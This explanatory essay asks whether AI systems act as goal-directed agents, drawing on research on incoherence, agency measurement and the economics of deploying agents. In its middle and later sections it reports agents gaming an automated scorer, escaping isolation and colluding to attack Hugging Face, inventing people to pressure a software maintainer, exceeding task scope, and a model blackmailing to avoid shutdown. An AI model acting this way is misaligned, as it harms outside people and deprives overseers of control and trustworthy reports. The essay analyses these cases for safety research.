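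Their other evidence is a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But a commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that people judge a thermostat to be more coherent than Google. A company with many aims can still pursue each of them far more effectively than a thermostat can control a room's temperature.

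Inconsistent errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As predicted, variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias didn't change. In the middle row of the table, averaging groups of four independent answers would cut the variance from 12 to 3 and leave the squared bias at 4, so error-incoherence would fall from 75% to 43%. Agents usually can't average their actions, because they can't undo one and try again. Where developers can use averaging, a larger share of the remaining errors will be consistent.

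### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

However, error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is due to variance, not the size of the error. Suppose a model's squared bias and variance are both 1 on short tasks, but 4 and 12 on long ones. Its error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, yet its consistent error, the squared bias, is four times as large. RobertM makes a similar point about a powerful model that makes hardly any errors, most of them due to variance. Hägele and colleagues reply under the post that this would be an improvement, because any bad behaviour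 would be less likely to stay the same across copies of the model or over time.

Bias and wrong goals also don't always go together. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a bias but presumably no goal of misleading chemists. A good poker player does have a goal, but bluffs unpredictably because that is the best way to win. Consistent habits can also produce inconsistent results. If a model in the block experiments always measured each block just once, random measurement errors would make it build a different tower each time, and most of the damage could count as variance even though the habit causing it never changed.

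*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests experiments to find out what causes the rise in models' inconsistency. A model on a long task might forget something it read early on, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. Researchers could repeat the forgotten information just before the model decides, or offer it a chance to ask for more, and see which errors disappear. The post reports no results, but predicts that forgetting accounts for most of the rise.

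Another limit is that bias is defined only relative to a set target, such as the right answer to a question or a list of software tests. Hägele and colleagues think that what developers rewarded in these tasks differed little from what they wanted. Where the two do differ, they worry that the difference would make up most of the error as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink. Their prediction therefore doesn't cover goals that developers reward by mistake, and they think it makes research on such mistakes relatively more important. This is a large exception, since badly chosen rewards are one of the main reasons to expect AI to have the wrong goals.

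RobertM complains that the paper also assumes that models don't deceive their developers. Hägele and colleagues answer that a deceptive model would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. It would show that bias once it stopped pretending, but if it behaved well whenever researchers tested it, their tests would not reveal it.

Another commenter on the post gave the best argument for the inference. A common fear is that training will make AI very good at achieving goals without giving it the right ones. Such a system would know the best way to pursue its wrong goal, so it usually wouldn't act at random. If capable models mostly fail at random, that is some evidence that they aren't like this, though the commenter called the evidence extremely weak.

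Hägele and colleagues put more trust in the trend with size, because trends measured in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones, but that trend is the least clear part of their results. They did the research in summer 2025, and companies have since replaced the models they tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later look more like they were steadily pursuing a goal than getting distracted. After criticism, Hägele and colleagues conceded that "incoherence" was a confusing name and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised the paper and the blog post.

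The results still count against the assumption that a more capable model will automatically make more consistent errors, but they don't show how likely a very capable system is to pursue a wrong goal.

### Whether anyone can measure goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either a system's behaviour or its internal states.

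Among behavioural measures, Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise one by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system has a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises for that goal. The standard example is a mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze. But if there is no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard think the measure used by Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid some problems of this kind. With no cheese, full use of the mouse's abilities would do no better than random movement, so the formula would divide by zero and be undefined.

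A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would take the same path in each case. Researchers could test it again with cream cheese, but there would always be further descriptions to tell apart. In the experiment with keys, for example, nobody could tell from a maze without a key whether a model wanted only to reach the goal square or also liked to collect keys on the way.

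Other agents make the calculation much harder. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and the first sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and which is more likely depends on what it expects the first to do. The difficulty of working this out grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI agents that deal with people and with one another face the same problem.

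Looking inside the system doesn't necessarily help, because two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. A system may also not represent its goal. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can be searching for cheese without having a concept of cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

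This is a fair warning about reading goals from weights, but it doesn't undermine the maze study much. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the activity of a single model, so they didn't need different networks to represent things the same way. Also, learning to classify points probably doesn't give a network a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well some model of an agent fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the observer. They accept that such scores can still be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. If a score from one set of tasks predicts how a model will behave on others, as the block experiments suggest it might, developers can use it for forecasting without settling what a goal is. They would still need to check that the prediction holds outside the laboratory, where nobody has specified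 one goal in advance.

Rajcic and Søgaard would put many agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, including whether they persist after setbacks and respect norms, rather than trying to identify their goals first. How useful this is depends on how closely the simulations match the ways people use agents, and those keep changing.

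## Why companies deploy agents, and how those agents behave

Companies could use AI purely as a tool and have people carry out its recommendations. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicts that agents will usually outcompete these tools, for two reasons. Agents work faster and more cheaply because they don't wait for a person to read and approve their output. They also become more capable, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments learns more than one that can't.

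### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that applies to any process with several steps. Speeding up one step brings smaller and smaller gains, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. If an AI tool does nine hours of work on a job and a person then spends an hour checking it, the job will still take at least an hour however fast the tool becomes.

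| Speed of the tool | Job with the check | Job without the check | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 hours | 9 hours | 1.1 times as fast |
| 9 times as fast | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times as fast |
| 90 times as fast | 1.1 hours | 6 minutes | 11 times as fast |

The person's check always takes an hour, so as the tool improves, checking takes up nearly all of the job's time. Gwern thinks the gain in speed may justify replacing the person with an AI, even one that is worse in many other ways.

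Human checks can also become less useful. In advanced chess, each person plays with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern adds that most users want results, not advice. Someone who asks for directions would rather already be at their destination. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

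The table omits the value of the reviewer's check. If an hour of review costs $100 per job and prevents a $50,000 mistake once in 200 jobs, it prevents an average loss of $250 per job. The company should then keep the reviewer unless the delay costs more than $150 per job. The argument is therefore strongest for work where speed matters a lot and mistakes cost little. Drexler expects bounded services to be the cheaper option for much other work.

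### Learning by choosing

Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1,000 mg, and each test shows only whether one dose works. A passive learner, which receives results for random doses, needs roughly a thousand tests to locate the threshold to within 1 mg. An active learner, which picks the doses, can try 500 mg first, halve the remaining range each time, and finish in ten tests. Gwern cites theoretical results in which the number of examples needed to get the error down to ε grows with 1/ε for a passive learner but only with log(1/ε) for an active one.

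Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data somebody else collected. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that record couldn't learn to pick anything up. A robot that tries its best guess, sees what happens and adjusts can make progress. AlphaGo gained the same advantage by playing against itself rather than learning from human games alone.

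Gwern also argues that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

But many of Gwern's examples involve choices that have no effect outside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate, or which example to learn from next. A program can make these choices without any aim in the wider world, and its developers can still leave every outside action to a person. Language models also acquired much of their broad ability by predicting a fixed body of text, before developers trained them to act.

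Gwern doesn't find that kind of training reassuring. Gwern once thought the worry that a tool might contain planning processes with dangerous goals was mostly theoretical. Then GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

### Google DeepMind's forecast

Ten years later, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that can do more than large organisations of people. Their paper, *From AGI to ASI*, accepts that such a system needn't be an agent in theory and could instead be an oracle, or a predictor like Scientist AI. Developers could also build "myopic" systems, which optimise only for immediate rewards and so have less reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown.

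Even so, they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive during and after training. They warn that with fewer corrections, an agent relies more on its internal objectives, which makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals in ways nobody intended.

These forecasts depend on what people prefer to buy and build, and therefore on prices, laws and accidents, all of which can change. Like the competitive pressure that Bengio and colleagues describe, the forecasts don't depend on a theory of rational choice.

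### How far companies have moved

Large companies are moving towards agents, as Gwern predicted. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said theirs was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at about 22% at smaller organisations.

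The financial results are less clear. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings to AI, about the same as the year before, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. About 20% said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

This is only weak evidence against Gwern's economic argument. The earnings question covers every kind of AI, so it can't separate agents from tools. It also measures how many organisations notice any effect, not how large the effect is. And many of the large organisations had been scaling agents for less than a year.

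Agents can also handle much longer jobs than before. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the longest its current tasks can reliably measure.

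These figures are for jobs that models complete only half the time, so a company would still have to check a model's work on a sixteen-hour job. The figures also measure what models can do in tests, which may be very different from what companies let them do.

It is harder to tell how much of this work is open-ended. Tinkoff and colleagues define an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on its own. This definition covers both a system that processes invoices within a fixed procedure and one that works for days towards a broad objective, and the survey doesn't count them separately.

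Chatbots, unlike agents, mostly leave the action to the user. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. No more than 12% said it was scaling agents in any single business function, such as IT or marketing.

An agent that acts without approval can also be limited in what it does. Gwern's clearest case of AI that can't wait for people is high-frequency trading, where a program may have only a fraction of a second to act. But trading programs can do little except place and cancel orders. A company can therefore get most of the speed that Gwern's argument relies on from an agent with very few permitted actions.

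### What the agents were after

The clearest evidence about the goals of today's agents comes from tests that went wrong in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning.

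Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a pass from the automated scorer anyway. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, more than to find the answers.

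The agents already had a way to produce answers that looked correct. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Much of their effort therefore went into a problem that didn't exist, though it was sensible given what they believed. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply the next day, partly because many runs had ended and partly because the attack hadn't revealed anything useful about the scorer. We would expect a system to treat an instrumental goal this way.

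Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer. Others wanted the solution to a particular task or access to resources the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Reece (2026), they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried riskier strategies as they spent more effort on reasoning.

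The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations.

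| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. The difference between models is still striking, since about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs involved at least one such action.

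### What an assigned task explains

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, and the deception was a by-product of looking for a way to complete the task. The task also explains much of what happened at Hugging Face. An agent that has to pass a test, and can't do so honestly, has a reason to investigate the scorer. We don't need to suppose that it wanted power or had anything against Hugging Face.

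Impossible tasks seem to be part of the cause. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But in other runs, agents did the same even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

An assigned task also doesn't explain why an agent accepts some means and rejects others. A locksmith hired to open a safe doesn't usually kidnap the owner, even if nobody has ruled it out. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, partly because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. At Hugging Face, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in.

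The task also doesn't fully explain why the agents helped one another. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task so that others could learn about the scorer. The agents that recruited them looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Having nothing to lose explains why an agent might agree, but helping still did nothing for its own task. Wijk and colleagues attribute some of this cooperation to a general inclination to help "peers", which nobody had assigned them to do.

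Other experiments show that agents with the same task can behave very differently, so the task alone doesn't determine what they do. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and many of the others copied the trick. But some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

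The difference may come from training. Developers who reward a model for finishing hard tasks may also reward persistence, and perhaps cheating they don't notice. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Until someone does, we can't tell whether these agents were pursuing a passing score as a goal or following a habit of never giving up. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same either way, but developers might find a habit easier to train away.

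### How companies responded

The incidents continued after July. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a case in which agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, its second such pause in three months.

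OpenAI paused advanced AI training for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on October 1 with internet access barred. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified this.

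These measures restrict what agents can reach but don't make them less agentic. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes building an offline world for models to train in. AISI also plans tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Neither organisation responded by replacing agents with tools or predictors.

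The responses still show that companies have some choice about agency. OpenAI could stop training and revoke internet access. Such a company could also limit how long its agents run or require approval for certain actions. It is less certain that it would keep these limits if its competitors didn't. Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, but Genewein and colleagues point out that commercial and military competition discourages slowing down alone.

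### Limits of the evidence

The incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Investigators looked closely at these runs because something had gone wrong in them, and the runs took place under unusual conditions. AISI had switched off safety filters, and OpenAI says that models in development may not have finished their safety training. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

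The Hugging Face figures also depend on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. Yet nearly all the agents on the message board at the height of the attack took part. The 2% figure may be low only because most agents either had tasks they could solve or never found the board.

Much of the information comes from the companies themselves. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail about the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report, though the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it. The McKinsey figures have a similar weakness, because they record what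 respondents believe about their own organisations.

In all of these cases, people had given the agents a task. We can therefore learn a lot from the incidents about how far agents will go to complete a task, but very little about whether an AI without one would develop its own aims.

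## What is lost by assuming agency

Investigators explained the July 2026 break-in by saying that the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. That explanation can be useful even if nobody knows whether an AI wants anything. We can treat agency as a modelling choice and ask what it helps us predict and what it leads us to overlook.

### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do. From the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and goals to it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the intentional stance is only a strategy for prediction and explanation, so we can adopt it without claiming that the system really has a mind.

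The intentional stance helps with some things much more than others. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, which physics predicts directly. AlphaGo, like a chess program, is easier to predict if we suppose that it wants to win. But it contains a network that can play well without looking ahead at all, so the stance can work well even for a system that does no planning.

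Richard Ngo objects that the stance predicts well only when we already know which goals are likely. We know roughly what people want and what thermostats are for, but we don't have that knowledge about a network with a trillion parameters. Suppose an AI buys extra computing power. It might be trying to finish its task sooner, to run copies of itself, or to spend its whole budget because training rewarded that. Each goal explains the purchase, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do next.

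### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device model specifies directly how a system responds to each input. An agent model specifies a goal, and works out which actions would achieve it. The test compares how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind of model, averaged over all the models of that kind. With even prior odds:

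P(agent, given the path) = A / (A + D)

A is the path's probability under the agent models and D is its probability under the device models. If A is 0.2 and D is 0.05, the agent description gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. Someone who gave the agent description a 10% chance beforehand would now give it 31%.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small maze with four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended on the last move and whatever was in the next cell. In the agent models, the triangle headed for a balloon by the shortest route, with some mistakes.

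| What the triangle did | Goals the agent models allowed | Better description | How many times as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | One fixed balloon | Device | Nearly 300 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | One fixed balloon | Agent | 940 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | One fixed balloon | Agent | 98,000 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another | One fixed balloon | Device | 1 trillion |
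| The same path again | A balloon that can change | Agent | 700 trillion |

The last two rows describe the same path. The verdict reversed only because Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent models to include changes of goal. The test also has to choose between the two descriptions even when neither fits well. When the triangle moved at random, both fitted badly, but the device description still got 92%.

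Allowing more goals doesn't automatically favour the agent description. If every possible history counts as a goal, some goal fits any path, as with Shah's twitching robot. But the agent description then has to spread its probability over a vast number of goals, most of which fit badly. Allowing any computer program to count as a device also puts a fixed limit on the agent description's advantage, because a program can contain a planner.

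A result of 0.8 therefore means that, for an observer with these particular models, the agent description accounts for the behaviour four times as well as the alternative, not that there is an 80% chance the system contains a goal.

### Is agency a natural kind?

SJ Beard argues that agency isn't a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is divided and not just what we find useful. Beard takes inspiration from Parfit's view that once we know how someone's memories and character continue over time, there is no deeper fact about whether they are the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent.

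Beard worries that people who forget this will mistake a simplified model, the goal-directed utility maximiser, for what real agents are like. They will then treat every departure from it, in people or machines, as an imperfection that progress will remove.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the system causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls a set of such choices a frame. It suggests that we might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain, but leaves the details to later work.

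*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that treating agency as relative to a frame of reference makes it a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. But a train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, and the train still has a definite speed relative to the track. Similarly, once observers agree on a frame, they can be right or wrong about what the system does in it.

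*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. A driverless car passes because it will take another route when it learns that a bridge has closed. A thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake fails because it will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. But Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the observer includes.

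Chai and Railton defend a more robust view, on which the capacities that make up agency form a "functional kind" because they work together to get things done. A sponge larva swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but it isn't using information to get anywhere. This contrast is a good reason to think that agency is more than a convenient category. But the larva gives no reason to think that agents become utility maximisers as they improve, which is the idea Beard is worried about.

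### What the agent model can hide

Some harm comes from failures that serve no goal. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that neglects a nuclear plant for French poetry, causing a meltdown. An investigator who assumed the AI was pursuing a goal might look for what it gained from the meltdown and miss that the plant needed a backup operator.

The "Hot Mess" paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect random failures. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and hardly any systems that do this act as optimisers, so developers have to work hard to produce one that does. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* quotes a reply from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that hardly any such systems write grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. This reply is strong because companies are trying very hard to train models that stay on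 course through long tasks, but it leaves open how often those models will still go wrong at random.

Harm can also come from several systems without any of them aiming at it. Suppose two pharmacies each sell a rare drug for about $20 and use programs to set their prices. One program sets its price at 1.25 times the rival pharmacy's, and the other at 0.99 times. Each round of changes raises both prices by about 24%, so after ten rounds the drug costs about $168. Neither program has high prices as a goal, and inspecting either one alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

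Ngo similarly argues that people took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals made slightly better tools or explored slightly further. AI systems could likewise gain power without seeking it, for instance because people gave it to them. A commenter on the post about the "hot mess" paper says that the ants' ideas about how things should be won't matter for long if more capable creatures move in next door, even if those creatures have no single grand project.

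The agent model can also narrow the designs people consider. Researchers who ask which goal to give an AI that allocates hospital beds have already assumed one system with one goal. They could instead have one program forecast demand and another suggest allocations, with doctors making the decisions and patients able to appeal. Beard observes that we often guide institutions this way, using vague mission statements, checks and balances, and social norms rather than an exact objective.

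Beard admits to having no worked-out proposal for AI along these lines. Commercial demand for agents is a good reason to study them, but not to stop looking for alternatives.

Finally, assuming agency can lead us to read a lasting preference into a single answer. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time. Someone who asked only once might have concluded that the model feared disconnection, or that it didn't mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance useful for language models, but harder to apply to them than to people or animals. What a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

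*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that attributing beliefs to a thermostat is a harmless shortcut, but that a language model's fluency can keep us attributing beliefs to it long after doing so has stopped being convenient. We could keep the agent description by letting the model's goal depend on its context, much as Orseau and colleagues let the triangle change balloons. But we would then need to know how the context determines the goal before we could predict anything.

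### What the opposite assumption can hide

Assuming there is no agent also carries risks, most obviously that we may miss instrumental behaviour. People give an AI agent a goal and leave it to find the means, so to anticipate those means we have to ask what would help it reach the goal. A developer who only listed how models had responded to past prompts might have seen no reason to protect Hugging Face, but asking what would help an agent with an impossible task might at least have led them to think of the scorer.

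Training can also produce goals that nobody asked for, which Bengio and colleagues include under implicit agency. In Ngo's example, an AI rewarded for collecting resources in a small training environment develops the goal of collecting as many as possible everywhere. He thinks agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, and that a system trained mainly to answer questions might never acquire them. But he expects economic pressure to favour training that does select for them.

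In a 2025 test scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If so, the behaviour came from the training data without anyone intending it.

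This is weak evidence that the model had a lasting goal of survival, since it may have been playing the part that the scenario suggested. The test was also meant to produce something vivid to describe to policymakers, according to a comment by a member of Anthropic's alignment team that Willison (2026) reproduces. Still, a developer who had ruled out agency from the start would have had no reason to run the test.

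### Ideal agents and bounded ones

*We are confused about agency*, a forum post about research on the foundations of agency, argues that we shouldn't expect a neat theory that tells us when to use each model. Its author thinks expected utility works quite well for ideal agents, but agents with limited computing power may need different models for different purposes.

The post compares agency to biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution, and face the same physical limits, but they use many different mechanisms. Agents may be similar. If so, researchers would do better to study particular problems, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it, than to look for a single theory of agency.

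One critic replied that the failures of expected utility are clues to a better theory, much as puzzles in physics led to Einstein's work on space and time. The critic also said that a full theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal ones as the limits disappear. The author answered that this describes what such a theory would have to look like, but doesn't show that one exists. Another commenter noted that biologists before Darwin also knew a great deal but lacked the most important idea. The author is only about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for our present understanding, which seems reasonable because it is hard to rule out an idea that nobody has had yet.

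### When each model earns its use

The agent model is useful when a short list of goals, written down in advance, predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose the agent converting the payroll program has copied real salary records to get its tests to pass. Its developers can block access to the source it used and watch what it does. If it looks for the records elsewhere, but stops once they give it realistic test data, the goal of passing the tests has correctly predicted both responses.

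If the agent instead behaves differently on every run, or rewording the instructions changes its apparent goal, its developers will learn more from error rates and records of how it responds to different prompts. If the result depends on how several systems react to one another, as with the two pharmacies, they need a model of all the systems together.

The agent model can be worth using to decide on precautions even when it is probably wrong. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that the model fits their system, and a 10% chance that such an agent would misuse a password and cause $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $20,000, so they should remove the password if this costs less than that. Beard tells a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who advised workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. Nobody thought the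 uranium wanted anything, but imagining that it did made people more careful.

Assuming agency calls for more caution when designing and training an AI. Uranium behaves the same way however people think about it, but what people write about AI can end up in its training data. Beard warns that if developers describe their systems as single-mindedly pursuing goals, or build their training methods around that idea, it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail suggests that this may already have happened once.
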